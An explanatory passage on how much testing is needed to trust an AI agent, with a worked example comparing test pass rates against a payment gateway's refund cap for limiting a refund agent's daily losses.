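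How good an agent's test results must be depends on how its work will be used. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. They expect autonomous work in critical infrastructure to require success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating those rates would take about 3,000 to 300,000 runs without a failure. Tests at the upper end would be impractical for most long tasks, so the case for relying on tests is strongest where failures are tolerable or someone can catch them.

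Estimating the refund agent's possible losses requires both kinds of evidence, because the pass rate indicates only how often the agent fails and the gateway limits only the size of each refund. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a day. A pass rate of at least 99% means an average of at most 100 failures a day, provided the test tasks resemble real requests. The gateway caps each refund at $500. If the gateway also allows only one refund per request, the average loss from wrong refunds is at most about $50,000 a day.

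The shop could reduce this to $10,000 by lowering the cap to $100 and passing larger refund requests to its staff. To get the same reduction from testing alone, it would need an agent with a pass rate of at least 99.8% and about 1,500 runs without a failure to demonstrate that rate. At the earlier estimate of $30 per task, writing the additional 1,200 tasks would cost about $36,000. Lowering the cap is probably the better choice unless many refunds exceed $100, in which case the extra staff work could soon cost more than the tests.
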